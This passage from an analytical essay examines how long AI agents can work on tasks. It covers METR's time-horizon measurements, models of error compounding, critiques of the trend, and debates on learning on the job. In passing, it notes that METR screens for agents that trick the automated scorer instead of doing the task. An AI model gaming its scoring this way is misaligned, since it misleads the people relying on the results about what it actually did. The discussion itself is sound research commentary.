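The models also generalised only to moderately longer problems. The Sudoku model generalised from puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells to puzzles with 45, about twice as many. The *h1* model generalised from chains of five to chains of eight, on which it succeeded 2% of the time. If every stage of a curriculum could double the length of the tasks, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 160-hour working month would take seven or eight stages. *The Horizon Gap* points out that no theory can yet predict how performance declines as tasks get longer,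 so nobody knows whether the later doublings would work as well as the early ones.

A curriculum also would not eliminate the compute needed for long attempts. If each stage uses the same number of attempts and each attempt is twice as long as in the stage before, the final stage takes about half of all the compute. The curriculum makes success likely enough for the model to learn, but developers still have to run month-long attempts at the end. They can reduce the compute needed by getting more information from each attempt, which requires experts to imitate, intermediate results to check or a critic with accurate estimates.

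Some necessary skills may appear only in very long tasks. A working month at human reading speed is about two million tokens, twice the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) that Chengxi Taylor used as her reference point. A model can summarise its work whenever the window fills up and continue from the summary, but it then has to learn what to keep. Taylor proposed using RL to train this skill along with the task. An error in the summary might do no damage until weeks later, so feedback on what to keep can also be slow.

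Frequent results do not guarantee success either. General Reasoning built a simulation in which models started with £100,000 and bet on a year of English Premier League football. Every leading model tested lost money on average, even though a football season produces new results almost every week. Taylor blamed the industry's focus on coding and other procedural tasks, which have few acceptable solutions and no competitors with different beliefs. The models had not trained on the simulation, so practice might improve their results. But their losses suggest that skill at checkable coding tasks does not automatically carry over to a long series of decisions under uncertainty.

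## How accuracy on single steps becomes success on long tasks

Models might also get better at long tasks without any long attempts in training, because small improvements on each step add up over many steps. Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the result, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model finishes half the time:

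n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the same chance holds for 693 steps, and at 99.99% for 6,931. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points to the score on a one-step test, which few benchmarks could detect, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. When errors are rare, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length.

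### Why steady progress can look explosive

Suppose the error rate falls as a power of training compute, so that it equals a × C^−α, and compute grows by a factor of g each year from a starting value of C₀. After t years, the length is:

n ≈ (0.69/a) × C₀^α × g^(αt)

The length therefore grows by the same factor, g^α, every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the Chinchilla scaling law that halving the error rate takes about 90 times more compute. The table applies this estimate to a model that starts with a 1% error rate.

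| Training compute | Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 69 |
| 90 | 99.5% | 138 |
| 8,100 | 99.75% | 277 |
| 729,000 | 99.875% | 554 |

The gain in accuracy halves from one row to the next, while the gain in length doubles. Both columns describe the same progress, and which one matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so better models eventually make little difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so he keeps benefiting as models improve.

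This calculation explains the exponential shape of progress better than its speed. Redwood Research's estimates imply that effective compute grows 16-fold a year. At that rate, the 90-fold increase needed to double the time horizon would take about 20 months, but METR's time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Either errors fell much faster than the pretraining curve implies, perhaps because of RL, or models improved in some other way, such as by recovering from their mistakes.

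### Testing execution without planning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how long models can keep up a very easy task. To test execution separately from planning, they gave each model the plan and all the facts it needed. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

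The researchers first had seven Qwen and Gemma models answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although most had nearly the same accuracy on a single turn. This supports the case for short-horizon training, since the benefit of a larger model may show up only on longer tasks.

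Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the simple formula does not allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, possibly because pretraining teaches models to predict how a text will continue, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy over 100 turns of correct answers, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

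Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. At turn 100, Qwen models trained with RL to reason were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't reduce accuracy. RL may also have made the models less likely to simply continue the preceding text.

In a final test, models had to add as many numbers as they could in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula implies that GPT-5 was about 99.99% accurate per step and Claude about 99.95%, so a gap of about 0.04 percentage points led to a fivefold difference in length. However, a model can add numbers in any order, so this test is less sequential than most long work. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary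 for success on long real-world tasks, but not sufficient.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Like a radioactive atom, each agent then has a half-life, which equals its METR time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

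If this is right, an agent's 80% horizon, the longest task it can do 80% of the time, should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise in the data. Later models fit less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures for 2026 models from METR's data as of October, the newest for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

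| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

Each ratio is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used. But all the ratios are below 0.32, so success falls more slowly with task length than it would under a constant risk. These agents do worse on shorter tasks and better on longer ones than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant risk.

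Human results depart from the half-life model even more. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. The model predicts only 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, though Ord gave the prediction as 6.25%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in favour of a curve with one more parameter:

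Chance of success = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the formula is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure at each moment appears to decline as the task goes on. The best-fitting k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With a k of 0.6, an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life model.

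Horizons are shorter when the required success rate is higher. For GPT-5, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies about seven seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and gives still other values, so Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### What a low ratio can't show

A low ratio could mean that an agent is less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task. It could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because METR's short and long tasks are different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. Its risk of failure stays constant within each task, yet its overall 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, nearly the same as GPT-5's. Ord mentioned the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to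 his first essay.

METR found direct evidence of such a mixture in tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, for METR's type of curve, any ratio below one quarter is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Every model in the table after Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below that threshold.

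Repeated attempts at the same task give more evidence about how the risk of failure changes during it. If the risk is constant, four successes in a row are as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Under Zhao's assumptions, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, meaning that the risk rises during the task, whereas Ord later concluded that it falls.

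Zhao's own experiments count against one of those assumptions, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. He gave two open reasoning models short problems and versions with twice as many steps, then compared their accuracy on the shared steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was longer. Much of the drop came from the longer lists they had to read. The apparent rise in risk may therefore mean that longer tasks have harder steps from the start.

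Part of the low ratio may also come from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6 cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The ratio more than doubled but stayed below 0.32. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans probably also lower the ratio.

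### Where the formula breaks down

The formula for n is too optimistic when steps get harder in longer tasks. In *h1*, for instance, the model trained on single problems solved only 4% of the chains of five, whereas the formula predicts about half based on its accuracy on single problems.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling of task length as equal progress may misjudge how much models improved in a given period.

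The formula is too pessimistic when agents can repair their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes 90% of its errors, 99% accuracy per step is equivalent to 99.9%, and the task length rises from 69 steps to 693, not counting the extra work. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A failed fix there need not ruin the result, and may help the agent find the cause. Learning to check and repair its work could therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can complete as much as a tenfold cut in errors would, and the agent can practise much of this on short tasks.

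Some long tasks also depend on a decision that isn't part of any short step. A scientist can run every experiment correctly for a month and still learn nothing useful because she chose the wrong question. If the agent makes this decision correctly with probability q, and gets each of n steps right with probability p, its chance of success is q × pⁿ. With q at 0.6 and p at 99%, the longest task it can complete half the time is 18 steps, compared with 69 if it always made the right decision. Raising p to 99.9% increases the 18 steps to 182. But if q is 0.4, the agent can't reach a 50% success rate at any length, even if it gets every step right.

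Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan, so their results can't be used to estimate q. GPT-5 failed some of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt, which suggests that q matters, because random slips would make some attempts at a task fail and let others succeed. Those tasks more likely required something GPT-5 couldn't do at all, in which case making fewer slips on the other steps would not have helped.

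## The measured growth in the length of tasks AI completes

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI models can do longer and longer tasks. The AI Futures Project called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. If skills learned on short training tasks carry over to long ones, time horizons should grow even while most training tasks stay short.

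### How METR measures a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports over 800 attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

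The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks, such as fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Difficult research engineering in machine learning |

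An AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools) then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For tasks that allowed partial success, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. METR also looks for attempts in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Next, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

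Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes imply a β of about 1, so its predicted chance of completing a four-hour task is 20%. Groups of similar tasks get less weight, so four variants of one problem count as two tasks.

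Finally, METR plots the models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time.

### The record from 2019 to late 2026

Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 207 days over this period (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. o3 was clearly above the trend line, an early sign that growth might be speeding up.

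In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change of tasks caused much of this drop by lowering the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raising GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

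Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't solve. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, though only four of them reliably. METR's chart ended in May with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

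METR published a new version on November 20, 2026. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remained weaker where the work required judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

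| Version of the measure | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent leading models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

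The choice of starting year affects the growth estimate more than anything else in the table. Even with the same suite, a forecaster who uses the models since 2024 expects about five times as much growth in a year as one who uses the whole record. The 89-day estimate covers the fewest models, and the November figure suggests that it was somewhat too short.

Growth has nevertheless stayed well above the original rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the faster trend, included a scenario in which growth slowed to one doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. By November, no such slowdown had appeared.

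The acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work that developers train models on most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it in three measures of progress, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models can't use external tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in recent RL. However, Epoch AI had too little earlier data from this test to detect a modest change.

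### Uncertain lengths for the longest tasks

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. These tasks largely determine the time horizons of the newest models.

If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if METR's error were proportionally larger or smaller for long tasks than for short ones.

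For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year later with a horizon of 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If the long tasks were really half as long as METR thought, the later horizon would be six hours and the doubling time 4.6 months. The same mistake would hardly affect the full record, because it would remove only one of the about 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6. The long-run trend is therefore much more secure than the recent acceleration. One of the original paper's main authors made the same distinction in a note for METR, and credited his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out the risk to estimates of growth in 2025.

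An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also found the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

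People failed almost half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR leaves those attempts out when it calculates task lengths. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, because a person who fails after five hours gives some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR's author replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

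ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures indicate, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

### High success rates and other kinds of work

A 50% chance of success is too low for much real work. A METR author notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are hard to spot. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the entire suite has. Almost all of those tasks would also need to be free of errors. If errors in the tests made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would fail them, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

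METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable guess about growth, but a user who needs 99% reliability would still start from a much shorter horizon. A longer 50% horizon may also save less labour than it seems to. A METR author points out that an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so a person would take longer to help each time.

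Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other domains, it found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. Horizons in the other domains also grew roughly exponentially. If horizons for screen-based work doubled every 3.6 months, the rate for software, they would trail those for software by about 19 to 24 months. The lag would be longer if they grew more slowly, as Epoch AI's findings suggest they might.

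The link between length and difficulty can even disappear. METR's author cites SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, on which a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, and he does not know why it didn't predict success.

### Passing a test and doing the job

METR's tasks are self-contained, so a newcomer can start without knowing a particular company or its software. Kwa and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters, using a small set of changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI agents' success was in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for larger tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for an experienced maintainer.

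Automatic scoring may also be too generous. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real open-source problems, because the code was poor or broke a project's conventions. A rejected change can still be useful if the agent fixes it after a reviewer's comments. But if maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, no model could exceed a 50% success rate by their standard, even on the shortest tasks. METR itself found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

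METR mainly replies that the realism of tasks affects how well agents perform more than how fast they improve. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This is good evidence that progress on messier work has not stopped. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison leaves out the work that is hardest to check.

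The same method gave an even shorter doubling time, around 70 days, on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues don't treat this as proof of faster progress, because the time estimates for those tasks assumed an engineer who already knew the code and seem to have been especially low for the easiest tasks. That would make older models' horizons look too short and the growth too fast.

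Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with AI companies' data on their own work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He estimates METR horizons for the newest models from their scores on a different index, so errors in that conversion contribute to the gap. But a gap this large is hard to explain by those errors alone, and it fits METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

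### What the trend shows about short-horizon training

The early part of the record is the clearest evidence that skill carries over to longer tasks. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to about 3.5 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months, which is almost the same as the long-run trend. Developers trained these models mainly to predict the next token, with some later training on human ratings of short answers. This growth didn't require training on complete software tasks several minutes long.

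But task length grew only from seconds to minutes. Kwa and colleagues say tasks shorter than a minute mostly test professional knowledge, which a model can get from reading. The results from this period can't show whether the same training would have enabled models to complete tasks that take days.

Horizons have since reached days, but developers now also train models with far more RL and longer attempts, and they rarely publish how long those attempts are. A model could reach a 12-hour horizon through carry-over from one-hour tasks or by training directly on 12-hour tasks. Under the horizon length hypothesis, training on the 12-hour tasks would take about 12 times as much compute for that stage. The faster growth since 2024 is therefore weaker evidence for carry-over than the slower growth before it.

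Training on long tasks may also take less time than the tasks' length for humans suggests, because agents work faster than people. METR attributes this speed partly to agents writing code in one go and needing to look up less.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at why agents failed. The main problem in 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 was that it kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with only 2 of 32 failures by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1's failures were on harder tasks. It is still compatible with Goedecke's explanation of later progress, since half of o1's failures were of the kind that training in persistence might fix.

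Automatic scoring makes it harder to tell how far these skills extend. A METR author points out that developers can train models on any task a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would need graded tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, and he thinks these would be hard to make. The trend therefore shows that models trained largely on checkable tasks can do much longer checkable tasks.

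### Whether month-long tasks are really long

Cotra has questioned whether the measure still makes sense for tasks that take weeks. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to divide, but its parts still affect each other. Teams routinely split a month-long software project into parts that people can work on at the same time. Cotra suspects that most projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

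If she is right, models may not need to train on month-long attempts. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage other agents, give each one part of a project and keep records so that none of them has to remember everything. Agents could also write far more documentation than people do.

Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. The longest training tasks might then have to cover the planning rather than the whole project. Her colleague Tom proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a large team rather than one person. By that measure, a project that ten people can split up and finish in a week would count as much easier than a proof that one mathematician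 needs a year to find.

### If training compute grows more slowly

METR plots horizons against dates, which don't themselves cause progress. Over the same period, developers were rapidly increasing training compute and improving their algorithms. Kwa and colleagues warn that the trend could slow if compute grows more slowly, although better algorithms might partly make up for this. The trend could also speed up if developers get better at training agents or if AI automates AI research.

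A simple estimate of the possible slowdown assumes that horizons grow as a fixed power of effective compute. Horizons currently grow tenfold a year while effective compute, by Redwood Research's estimates, grows about 16-fold, so the power is about 0.84. If training runs stopped getting larger, better algorithms alone would increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year. Horizons would then grow about 3.5-fold a year and double every 6.6 months, close to the pace of the original trend.

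The slowdown would be worse if algorithms also improved more slowly, which is plausible because researchers need compute to test new ideas. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from a factor of 4.5 to its square root, about 2.1, horizons would double every 13 months. Growing from a 40-hour work week to a 167-hour work month requires about two doublings, which would take about seven months at the current pace, 14 months if only the training runs stopped growing, and 27 months if algorithmic progress slowed as well.

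These figures assume that the relationship between compute and horizons stays the same as tasks get longer. If longer tasks need proportionally more training compute, the power would fall over time and each doubling would take longer than the last. If month-long projects mostly divide into shorter tasks, as Cotra suspects, later doublings could be easier than earlier ones.

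## Work without quick feedback: judgment and learning on the job

Most of the tasks behind METR's trend have results that a program can check. Much valuable work does not, and critics of short timelines argue that this work depends on abilities that no affordable amount of additional short-horizon training would produce. They usually mean the ability to learn a new job while doing it, or good judgment about questions with no answer key.

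### Why learning may itself need long training

Cotra's case for long horizons rests on her view that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training algorithm, gradient descent, is far less efficient because it applies the same simple correction rule to every example. Cotra suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what new information means and adjust only the relevant beliefs or habits. For example, a driver can learn from one skid to slow down on wet leaves.

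Cotra expected developers to need meta-learning because researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. Evolution seems to have done something like meta-learning. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or sniff out drugs, although nothing in their ancestors' lives resembled these jobs. Cotra inferred that natural selection had tuned animal brains for learning over hundreds of millions of generations, and she used the length of a generation as her default horizon for meta-learning.

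This claim is about the length of each data point. Cotra separately addressed the possibility that training would take as much computation as evolution did, which she considered much less likely.

She described two forms such training could take. Developers could put many copies of a model in a simulated world where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years per attempt, hoping to start an arms race in general intelligence. Or they could keep ordinary tasks such as coding and writing but give feedback much less often. A model might spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result.

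The weakest step in the argument is the inference from evolution to AI training. Evolution had to wait for animals to reproduce, but a developer can test how much a model has learned after a minute or an hour. Cotra herself gave a reason to expect that training on shorter horizons would partly carry over to longer ones. People can work towards outcomes more than a generation away, which is longer than the lifetimes over which selection acted.

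Pretraining alone, with feedback on every token, also gave GPT-3 some ability to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. But Cotra noted that a person could do most of these tasks in under a minute from a description. GPT-3 was therefore evidence that short-horizon training can produce a model that learns simple tasks quickly, but learning a profession is much harder.

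### The cost of learning a new video game

Cotra's test case was the model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With her assumptions, the formula for training compute gives:

3,600 × 10¹¹ × (1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Her report has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be, which would give about 4 × 10²⁶. But her stated result matches 3 billion parameters, so the 10¹¹ is probably a mistake.

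The bracket comes to about 65 billion data points. If each takes an hour of play, that is more than 7 million years, about 18 times as much as AlphaStar needed to master one game, StarCraft. After this training, the model should be able to learn new games within hours.

Cotra knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person even several minutes to learn. She thought models might have been too small and horizons too short. The skill also had too little commercial value to justify the cost, so unsurprisingly nobody had managed it.

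Compute can no longer be the main obstacle. PaLM used about an eighth of the required amount in 2022, and if training runs kept growing at their earlier rate, the largest in 2026 would use about 250 times as much as PaLM. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover, is a close modern equivalent of Cotra's test. If a model that had not practised on similar games needed no more moves than a person, that would be strong evidence against her argument, provided its developers had not used long training attempts to teach it to learn. A model that did well only after practising on thousands of similar games would show the kind of skill she already expected from standard training.

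### Patel's dilemma

Patel's December 2025 complaint about custom training environments is half of a dilemma for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. If models will soon learn on the job, practice in these environments is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He defined AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed why people are useful. A human worker can learn both the way one laboratory prepares its slides and the laboratory's next small task from ordinary feedback, while it isn't worth building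 a training pipeline for each.

His second example was robotics. People can operate today's robots by remote control after very little practice, which suggests the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

When AI agents made changes to METR's own code, they performed like outside contractors, who were much slower than the maintainers. This supports his view that local knowledge matters. An agent that started every task as a newcomer would lack much of the advantage that experienced employees have.

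AI companies' purchases of practice environments are weaker evidence. A company that can sell a better spreadsheet agent this year has good reason to buy these environments even if it expects them to be obsolete in three years. The purchases suggest only that companies don't expect AI that learns like a human before the investment pays off.

Patel considered the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. He agreed for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thought most jobs depend too much on company-specific skills. These skills can also change from day to day.

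A more ambitious objection is that current methods only need to produce an automated AI researcher, because millions of copies of it could then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel found this very implausible. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it. He also argued that an AI researcher doesn't need to practise making PowerPoint slides, so companies that train models to make them must expect to have to teach such skills separately.

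This objection is stronger than he allows, because much of the research has quick feedback. A program can measure how many examples a small model needs to learn a task, so an AI could test thousands of new learning algorithms in a short time. It would take longer to establish whether the best one also works in a large model that learns a job over several months.

### Workarounds and gradual progress

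Patel had argued much of this in an earlier essay, where he compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves. The next has to start from written notes on what went wrong, and no child could learn the instrument that way.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a model can keep notes of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more and build tools for later attempts, and that developers can restart it from exactly the same state as often as they like. Patel had complained that a model helped well with an essay only after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, and that it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggested saving such examples and supplying them at the start of the next session. To stop a coding agent from undoing an optimisation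 because it has forgotten the reason for it, he proposed writing the reason into the code, as human programmers do.

These workarounds help most with lessons that someone can write down, such as a style preference or the reason for a line of code. The biologist may find it much harder to put into words how she recognises a macrophage, although labelled slides might work instead.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that human learning is expensive. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and many new employees bring in no profit for years. Companies have had little reason to invest that much in a specialised model when the next general model might soon outperform it. He expected such investments to become worthwhile if general progress stalled.

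Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, agreed that learning on the job is very useful but didn't think it required anything fundamentally different from RL. In his view, people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same, using colleagues' comments and its own assessment of the outcome. Current models are worse at this because they learn less from each example and can't judge their own success reliably enough. He considered both differences of degree, and thought models were improving at both.

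If Greenblatt is right, work without quick feedback is mainly more expensive to train on, rather than different in kind. His point about self-assessment is harder to resolve. A model trained on its own ratings will get better at whatever it rates highly, including work it wrongly rates as good. This does little harm when the work is a program with tests, since the tests catch the error, but in business strategy the error may be corrected only after a year of bad decisions.

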